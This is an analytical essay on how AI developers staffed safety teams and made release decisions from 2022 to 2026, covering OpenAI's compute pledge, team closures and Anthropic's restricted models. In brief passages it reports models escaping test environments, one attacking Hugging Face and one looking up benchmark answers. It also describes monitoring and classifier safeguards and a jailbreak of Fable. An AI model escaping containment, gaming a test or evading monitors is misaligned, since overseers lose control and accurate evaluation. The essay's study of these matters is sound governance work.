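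The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face with a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the remaining members it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

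In a joint post, Altman and Brockman said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less theory about future ones. There is a good case for this, since it is hard to learn how to control a system that nobody has built. But it is a weak reason for closing this team, because OpenAI had written in July 2023 that researchers could study many of the problems empirically using existing models, and the December experiments did that.

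Some of the team's work continued after it closed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that August that, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, some members had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. The bigger loss may have been the group itself, which had its own leaders, a deadline and compute that the company had publicly promised it.

### Why the team didn't get its compute

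OpenAI divides compute among its researchers in a budget that it revises every quarter. Between revisions, researchers can ask for extra capacity, which the company calls "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

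Executives refused the team's requests for compute while its total was far below the promised 20 percent. A company trying to keep the promise could easily have moved closer to it by granting them. This timing is more damaging than the refusals alone, because compute is scarce at every frontier developer and most research teams would like more of it.

Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise sincerely and then stopped caring about it when the promise's main supporter lost power. If the shortage existed from the start, the company probably never worked out how it would keep the promise. The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both, and people close to a team tend to take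 its side. But several gave the same account, and Leike complained publicly about compute when he left. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### What "20 percent" could have meant

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many readers took this to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would have. The South China Morning Post, for example, described it as a fifth of the company's computing power. In a later statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI specified that it meant compute secured by June 2023. One sensible justification for a fixed base is that a company can only be sure of the compute it already has. But because OpenAI was growing fast, the fixed base also made the pledge much smaller than a fifth of its future compute.

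The sentence also did not specify a schedule. Besides the even schedules of 20 or 5 percent a year, Kahn's source described one with 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of compute in 2023 and its fleet of chips tripled every year. The first row of the table gives the fleet's size. The other rows give the share of that year's fleet that would go to alignment under each reading, and end with the total number of units.

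| Reading of the promise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of the current fleet every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

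The most generous reading of the pledge gives forty times as much compute as the least generous. At 5 units a year, OpenAI could meet the literal terms of its pledge while devoting only half a percent of its compute over the four years to the problem it had said could lead to human extinction. By 2026, its fleet would provide all 20 units in less than three days.

Leike was right in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", since it would have been a huge budget for a team of that size. Compute is also more useful to researchers early than late, because they can build on what they learn. A schedule that provides most of the compute late is therefore the worst for alignment, though it is the easiest for the company.

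The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's actual share was 1 to 2 percent. The numbers in the back-loaded schedule happen to match, but Kahn's source gave them as an example of how someone might interpret the promise, not an estimate of what the team received. In the example above, a team with 1 or 2 units in its first year would have 20 to 40 percent of what it was owed even under the 5-unit reading. OpenAI could call that keeping the promise only if it planned to provide most of the compute near the end, but it closed the team in the first year.

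OpenAI's compute pledge may still apply even though the team has been dissolved. The company dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still show that alignment work across all its teams used a fifth of its 2023 compute. This would probably be easy after several years of growth, which is a good reason not to give the company much credit for it.

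A better promise would have specified a share of current compute, reported every quarter, with a named person responsible for the figure. It would also have defined what counts as alignment, because some training methods make a model both safer and more useful, and a company could reach almost any percentage by counting them.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's next closure, of its AGI Readiness team, was much less dramatic. OpenAI disbanded this advisory safety team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Brundage had worked mainly on the effects of language models and AI agents on society, the regulation of frontier AI, and policies on compute, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. The team's economic researchers, previously led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) reported that the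 other members would join various existing teams.

NBC DFW quoted OpenAI as confident that Brundage would "raise the bar for the quality of policymaking in industry and government" in his new role. The statement doesn't explain why the team could not continue under someone else. The economists went to an executive whose job matched their subject, but it is less clear who, if anyone, took over the question the team was named for, whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

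The closure came while OpenAI was considering becoming a more conventional business, and shortly after investors had put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The timing is consistent with commercial pressure having ended the team, but equally consistent with the team having closed because it was small and depended on one person who had no obvious successor.

By then OpenAI had announced another team, Mission Alignment. Altman said on 25 September 2024, the day Murati announced she was leaving, that Joshua Achiam would lead it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its purpose was to promote the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, describes the job as explaining OpenAI's goals to the public and its own staff, but also as keeping AI in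 line with human intentions in high-stakes situations. The first is communications work, which the team of seven could do, and the second is a large part of the alignment problem.

OpenAI disbanded the team by February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist", to study how the world will respond to AGI. A spokesperson said that the team's other members would do similar work in their new positions and described the change as routine for a fast-growing company, which may well be true. The team mostly explained the company's mission and had no way to stop a model, so closing it probably changed few technical decisions. For the same reason, the team's existence was poor evidence that the mission affected those decisions.

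### Preparedness and the 2026 merger

Preparedness could influence OpenAI's decisions more directly, because it ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, days before the British summit, with Aleksander Mądry as its head. Its job was to track risks from cyberattacks, personalised persuasion, models that copy and adapt themselves without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was also to write the company's policy for handling those risks, which became the Preparedness Framework. The timing suggests that government attention helped bring about the team, or at least influenced when OpenAI announced it.

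The team then lost two leaders within a year. OpenAI moved Mądry to another research role in July 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, but by the following spring he had stepped down to become what he described as an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. The newsletter Obsolete noticed the change on his LinkedIn page weeks later.

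In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head, at a salary of about $550,000. Altman wrote that applicants could help the company "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve" (Fortune, 2025). The salary suggests that OpenAI took the position seriously, but a team looking for its third leader in little over two years will have trouble resisting executives who want to release a model. Dylan Scandinaro got the job in early 2026 and held it for about five months.

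In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised the management above Preparedness. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His responsibilities had included alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over as interim head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

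On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026) published both accounts in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its first version, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

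The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say different senior people are now responsible for different dangers, including biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI listed a third area, AI that improves itself, and said the leaders of all three report to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

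They disagree about whether these people still form a team. For outsiders, the name matters less than whether someone still considers the test results together. The results for each danger can look acceptable separately while the combination is worrying, as when a model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving its own abilities. Constantin's article concludes that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain might, since all three leaders report to her, but an executive with many other duties can't replace a staff whose main job is to look for such combinations.

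Events in August provide some evidence that the testing continued. On 7 August, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it then tightened the rules for using the model internally. It would not have reached such an inconvenient conclusion if it had stopped testing. However, OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July after escaping from a test environment, so cyberattacks were the danger OpenAI was least likely to overlook in August. Its handling of risks from biological weapons or self-improvement would be a better test of the new structure.

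### What the 20 percent figure of 2026 refers to

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, unrelated to its 2023 promise. Fortune (2026) reported that new safety controls would add an average compute burden of 20 percent to "aspects of training". Because the figure applies only to those aspects, it does not show that OpenAI spends a fifth of its training compute on safety.

OpenAI's own wording is narrower. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", and that this share varies a lot between kinds of work. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights.

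Reinforcement learning uses compute both on the model's attempts at tasks and on updating its weights. Suppose a run uses 60 units on attempts and 40 on updates. Monitoring every attempt would add 20 percent of the 60 units, which is 12 units, or 12 percent of the run. If such runs used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring them would add 1.2 percent to the total. The 60/40 split and the one-tenth share are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can replace them with real figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not said what share of its compute it monitors.

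For all models at least as capable as one called Sol, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models use tools. Since 7 August it has also covered every internal or external use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that cost more to run. The investigators check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards.

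Unlike the 2023 pledge, the compute needed for monitoring grows with the amount of work OpenAI monitors. On the hypothetical 2026 fleet of 2,700 units, 1.2 percent would be about 32 units in one year, compared with the 20 units that OpenAI may have promised over four years. OpenAI could therefore now be using more compute to monitor its models than it ever promised for research on aligning superintelligent ones. Monitoring and that research are not interchangeable, because monitoring catches bad behaviour that detectors can recognise in existing models, while the Superalignment team was supposed to prepare for systems whose behaviour people could no longer judge.

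The spending is also weak evidence about OpenAI's mission, because its models had just broken into another company's systems and any business would add monitoring after that. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but conceded that the incident had made them more urgent. It also said that customers would not pay for the safeguards.

### Counting people and papers

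Compute is only one measure of a company's investment in safety, and the staffing figures are no better. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in late 2023, so 30 would have been about 4 percent of the company.

This is one former employee's count, made after he quit in April. It also depends on what he considered AGI safety. It excludes people who stop chatbots from helping with malware, whom OpenAI could reasonably call safety staff. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and did not offer another number. Still, Goldman's article names eight researchers who left in addition to Sutskever and Leike, which makes a loss of around 14 people plausible.

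By contrast, the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. The combined increase is about 90 percent. These percentages don't show how large the team was or whether it grew as fast as the rest of the company.

Studies of published research use a more consistent method but measure something different. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's CSET, used software to classify papers by subject and found that about 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That figure covers the whole field, most of which is in universities. The same year, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had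 published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine types of research.

A count like theirs can show which problems companies are neglecting. It is much less useful for estimating how much of a company's effort goes to safety, because developers increasingly keep research on capabilities secret. For example, if a company publishes 10 papers on safety and 90 on other subjects, then stops publishing 60 of the others for competitive reasons, safety's share of its papers rises from 10 percent to 25 percent without any researcher moving to safety work.

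Nobody has reliable figures, and knowing only whether a company has a safety team is not very informative. It will soon be even less so, because six large companies have agreed under a White House accord to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026.

### Safety teams at other developers

Microsoft had closed a well-known team before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023. An executive had told the team that the company was moving more of the work into individual product teams. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules.

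Meta followed in November 2023, when it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. Both teams dealt mainly with present harms such as bias, not with superintelligence. But the pattern closely resembles OpenAI's. In each case, the company dissolved a central team and said its work was now everyone's responsibility.

Google DeepMind's long-term safety researchers have kept their own team, which works on alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a council that recommends safety measures for AGI. Another council, which the chief operating officer co-chaired in 2025, reviews projects against the company's principles. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous capability can go on general release only after one of the company's governance bodies has accepted its safety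 case. On paper, this gives senior managers, but not the researchers who write the safety case, the power to block a release.

Anthropic comes closest to giving one person a veto, through its Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 it gave this role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the technical knowledge and standing to stop a model, but he also shared responsibility for the research that produced it, so the arrangement relied heavily on his willingness to overrule his own research colleagues. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead alignment research, which allowed some of the work OpenAI had dropped to continue.

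xAI's 2025 framework makes individuals, whom it calls risk owners, responsible for particular dangers. This resembles the way OpenAI has divided up Preparedness, and it has the same weakness if two dangers interact. Microsoft's superintelligence team combines the jobs most completely, since Suleyman leads the group that is supposed to build the system and has also promised to keep it under control.

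Despite these differences in structure, none of these companies lets a team of safety researchers stop a release against the wishes of everyone above them. Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks give the final decision to senior leaders, and at Google DeepMind and Anthropic the people with formal power to block a release are themselves senior figures.

### Separate or embedded teams

Some safety researchers disagree with OpenAI's critics, who usually treat the end of a separate safety team as proof that the company cares less about safety. After Superalignment closed, several experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

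Placing alignment researchers alongside the people who train models has advantages. Alignment researchers need to know how the company trains its models, and they need the people who train them to adopt their methods. A researcher who works with those people can suggest a different reward before a training run begins. A separate team may hear about the run only after it ends, and its report may go unread. Superalignment was a separate, prominent team led by the chief scientist, but it could not get compute after he fell out with the chief executive.

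The manager who decides an embedded safety researcher's pay, promotion and next project also wants the model finished on time. The researcher can end up doing no safety work without any executive ordering it, because one launch after another needs their help for a few weeks. Outsiders will find this hard to detect, because there is no separate safety team whose size they could track or whose closure they could report.

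The Information also saw grounds for suspicion in what OpenAI did next. The company's new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, and the new Safety and Security Committee, set up to advise the board, consisted of Altman and three other directors, who together made up half the board at the time. A company can move researchers closer to the work without giving its chief executive more control.

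Other industries have had longer to learn about safety teams. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigation board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff relied on funding from the programme they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority with control over the safety requirements and any exceptions to them. It also recommended that NASA headquarters have direct authority over the shuttle's safety organisation, which would have separate resources. Engineering work would stay with the shuttle programme, but managers with launch dates to meet could no longer waive safety requirements.

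Boeing shows what can go wrong when safety staff have formal power but no independence. American law allows some of the company's employees to approve parts of its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. These employees have the expertise and legal authority to refuse approval, but they work for the company that wants it. In a 2016 internal survey, which a congressional committee disclosed after the two 737 MAX crashes, 39 percent of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

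The best statistical evidence comes from banking. In 2013 the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. The risk officers may not account for all of this difference, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful ones. Banks can also measure their losses, whereas an AI developer may not learn how much risk it took until something goes badly wrong.

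In all three industries, where safety staff sat in the organization mattered less than who controlled their money and careers and whether their objections counted. An AI company could put its safety researchers inside the training teams and still have someone outside research set their budget and pay. It could also keep a small central group whose only job is to combine the test results and present them to the board. OpenAI's 2026 structure puts safety staff close to research, but Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so the same person has to handle the conflict when a test threatens to delay a model.

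OpenAI's new monitoring system includes one rule that relies less on anyone's influence. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the safety staff don't have to persuade anyone of the danger first. The rule covers only one kind of emergency in work already under way. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for releasing a model, and its leaders can still reject the safety group's advice on that decision.

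## Release decisions: when safety rules delayed, limited or failed to stop a model

Leaders who can reject a safety team's advice may still follow it, and a company's releases are the best public record of how often they do. Outsiders can compare the dates, prices and documents from a release with the company's promises. Between 2022 and 2026, developers restricted a few models at some disadvantage to themselves. They also released several models before finishing a review or publishing their test results.

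### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In between, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and more than 50 outside experts looked for ways to make it misbehave. No published rule required this, since the Preparedness Framework didn't appear until December 2023. No rival was about to release something similar, so the wait did OpenAI little commercial harm. OpenAI also spent some of that time making the model reliable enough to sell, which any business would have done.

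Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine in India an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still testing the model. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review major releases first, but it had not reviewed this one. The tests became public about a year and a half later, after a former OpenAI employee spoke to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

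Microsoft described the tests as small, and a review would have taken little effort. The lapse is more worrying for that reason, because a company that skips an easy review is unlikely to complete a demanding one. It also exposed a gap in OpenAI's safety arrangements, since the mission was OpenAI's but Microsoft deployed the model. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers later contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 successor, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra.

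When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it already had a safety framework and had promised the White House that it would test models before release. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had a commercial reason to hurry, because Google's annual developer conference began the next day.

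OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-4o, and its framework set no minimum time for them, so it could say it had followed its own rules. This looks like decoupling, in which OpenAI limited the procedure to what fit before the launch date. The system card came out almost three months after the model. It rated GPT-4o a medium risk, and the framework allowed OpenAI to release models with that rating. A longer test might not have changed the outcome, but OpenAI could not have known that when it chose the date.

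### Claude Opus 4 and a rule that worked

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is much better evidence in favour of written rules. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time sorted safeguards into numbered levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under Level 2.

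*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed Level 3 safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it launched the model with these stricter protections.

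Anthropic called this a precaution, but its policy arguably left it little choice. In a shorter statement, Anthropic said the higher level applied to any model it had not yet determined was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company could therefore add the safeguards or delay the launch for more testing, but it couldn't launch as usual while it was still uncertain. Very few corporate pledges about superintelligence put the burden of proof on the developer in this way.

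The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are phrasings that reliably get past a model's defences. To protect the model's weights from theft, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The weights are so large that copying them over a slow connection would take a long time, giving the company a chance to notice. Anthropic exempted some users from the classifiers, mainly so that legitimate scientists could keep working.

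All this required a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some harmless requests. It doesn't seem to have delayed the launch, because Anthropic had begun preparing after its previous model showed signs of approaching the threshold.

The most persuasive evidence that the rule mattered is that Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under Level 2. Its gains on the weapons tests were smaller, but it had the same maker, competitors and legal requirements. A general wish to look responsible would have applied to both models, so the test results and the rule probably explain why only one got the stricter safeguards.

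Anthropic met its Level 3 security standard at launch, but it had relaxed that standard eight days earlier. The amended policy no longer required the company to stop certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. On the day of the launch, the article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening its earlier promises.

It is also hard to say what a purely commercial company would have done. OpenAI added comparable safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 for much the same reason, and any large company would fear a biological attack planned with its product. But no attack or law forced Anthropic to act in May, and a purely commercial company could easily have waited for clearer evidence that the model was dangerous.

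### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google and xAI broke a less demanding promise, to tell the public what their tests had found. In July 2023 Google had agreed with the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it free to users of its Gemini app. Google published the first model card, its equivalent of a short system card, about three weeks after the release, with little on dangerous capabilities. A fuller version followed at the end of April.

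Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Companies do learn from limited trials, but a free app with millions of users is not a limited trial in the ordinary sense, and this reading would let Google decide when its own promise took effect. The missing information also turned out to be important, because Google later disclosed that the model had done well enough at hacking to trigger an internal early warning, though it had not reached the level at which the Frontier Safety Framework calls for stronger safeguards.

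xAI was later and had less of an excuse. It had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, but by the following February it had produced only a draft, and it then missed its own deadline for a final version. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. The day before, the existing Grok chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts on X, which would have given a cautious company a reason to postpone. An adviser to xAI said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results until 20 August, when the company published a model card and the final framework together.

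A company may have run the tests even if it published the document late. Publishing on time would not have shown much about either company's sincerity, because publishing existing results takes little effort. For the same reason, it is difficult to blame competition for the delay. Either company could have published the results it had without delaying its launch.

xAI's customers did not appear to mind. On 14 July, five days after the launch, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If a large buyer treats developers alike whether or not they have published their safety tests, a promise to publish does not tie anybody's hands.

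### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to a small group of partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, this was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially kept from all public use.

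Anthropic explained in the system card that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this to repair software, but attackers could use it to break in, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have access first. Before allowing widespread internal use on 24 February, it had also held, for the first time, a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

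Many outsiders thought the danger was real. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote that restricting Mythos sounded necessary because the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that the model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack exploiting a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

Yet Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Mythos from general sale, according to a footnote in the system card. The policy's assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Executives instead made the most restrictive release decision of recent years on their own judgement about a danger that the policy did not treat as grounds for withholding a model.

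No rule required Anthropic's executives to restrict Mythos, so the decision is better evidence that the company's mission influences releases than that its framework does. The executives presumably cared about something other than compliance. But they could also have decided the other way without breaking a promise, and no one outside the company could have held them to account for it.

The restriction also had commercial advantages. Fortune (2026) reported that draft announcements Anthropic accidentally made public in March described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes the company as saying that Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it planned to make the model much more efficient first. Anthropic's annualized sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months, The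 Information reported, and a shortage of servers was making its products less reliable.

If Anthropic's servers were already full, it gave up less revenue by limiting access to Mythos. Each request to Mythos would have displaced requests to other models, so the company lost only the difference in what customers would have paid. A purely commercial developer in the same position might well have limited access for a few months too, and benefited from the publicity.

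Safety concerns explain who got access to the model better than a shortage does, though cost probably affected the timing. Anthropic chose its partners for defensive security work, whereas a company that only wanted to ration an expensive model could charge more for it or offer it to the customers who spend the most. The leaked drafts also described a plan to begin with customers who would evaluate the model's uses in cybersecurity, which suggests that the company was already worried about hacking before the public knew about the model.

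### One model, two products

Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released the next version as what it called two configurations of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with those safeguards in place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

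When a Fable user asks for something that looks like hacking or dangerous biology, a classifier passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. In the month before the release, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. This left the other teams with fewer people, and the wide margin risked putting off customers, who dislike paying for a model that refuses ordinary work.

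The classifiers also made it possible to sell Fable at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Cynics ask why a company would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, and Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* gives a largely economic answer. According to Axios, the classifiers also rerouted some requests connected with distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. A company would have a commercial reason to want that safeguard even if it didn't care about hacking.

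On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It did so after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the danger had been small because much weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

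Anthropic chose the original safeguards before the export controls existed, although it was already working closely with the government. It added the stricter classifier later, under an order that had taken its best product off the market. Any company would have done the same, so the later change is evidence of the government's power rather than of Anthropic's mission.

Since then, protection has come to depend less on who can use the underlying model and more on the classifiers. On a hacking test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. A model that anyone can buy therefore has more hacking ability without its safeguards than one that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. If those safeguards hold, the public gets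 a useful model at little risk, but if someone finds a universal jailbreak, restricting Mythos will have done little more than give defenders some extra time.

### Meta keeps its weights

In July 2025, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would be careful about which models it published openly. In April 2026, the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

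Withholding Muse Spark's weights kept the promise, but the promise was so loose that publishing them might have kept it too. Meta reported that the model was within safe margins for the way it was being deployed, which leaves open whether the weights would have been safe to publish. Meta cited no dangerous capability that ruled out an open release.

The commercial explanation is simpler. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not make money by selling access to them. Two years later, after spending many billions of dollars, the company had more to lose by giving them to rivals. Meta lost some goodwill among developers who had built on its open models, but a company with no interest in safety would probably have accepted that loss too.

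### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced the same irreversible choice in October 2026 and chose a compromise. It announced that it would publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but said it had first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks. The company did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

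Unusually, Moonshot also reported how a similar version did without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
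| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They also moved the model from above DeepSeek's to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so an attacker who upgraded from K3 would still gain a great deal. Outsiders can test the published weights but not the version Moonshot held back.

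A low hacking score alone doesn't show restraint. K3 had also scored well below the leading American models in a joint British and American government evaluation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. If so, K3 was weak at hacking because of how Moonshot had built it. With K3.1 Pro, by contrast, the company had a stronger version and chose to release the weaker one.

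Moonshot gave up little that most customers would pay for. On a test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Moonshot also had governments to consider. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. That month the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew more scrutiny after escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

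China added pressure a week before the release by proposing to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. The proposal almost certainly came too late to cause the cuts, because Moonshot would have had only a week to filter the data and train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, but the company could have seen it coming.

Moonshot wants to build AGI, but it is not known for warnings about extinction or for a prominent safety team. It still weakened a model on purpose, so a developer evidently doesn't need either one to do that. Open weights may even have made the decision easier, because Moonshot could not rely on classifiers that any user could remove. We can't tell from this case whether Moonshot would make a sacrifice that hurt its main business. Anthropic came closer to that with its larger safety margin for Fable, which made the product worse for paying customers.

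### The releases compared

The table applies the five questions to each case. Where a company broke or stretched a rule, the table gives what it would have cost to follow the rule properly.

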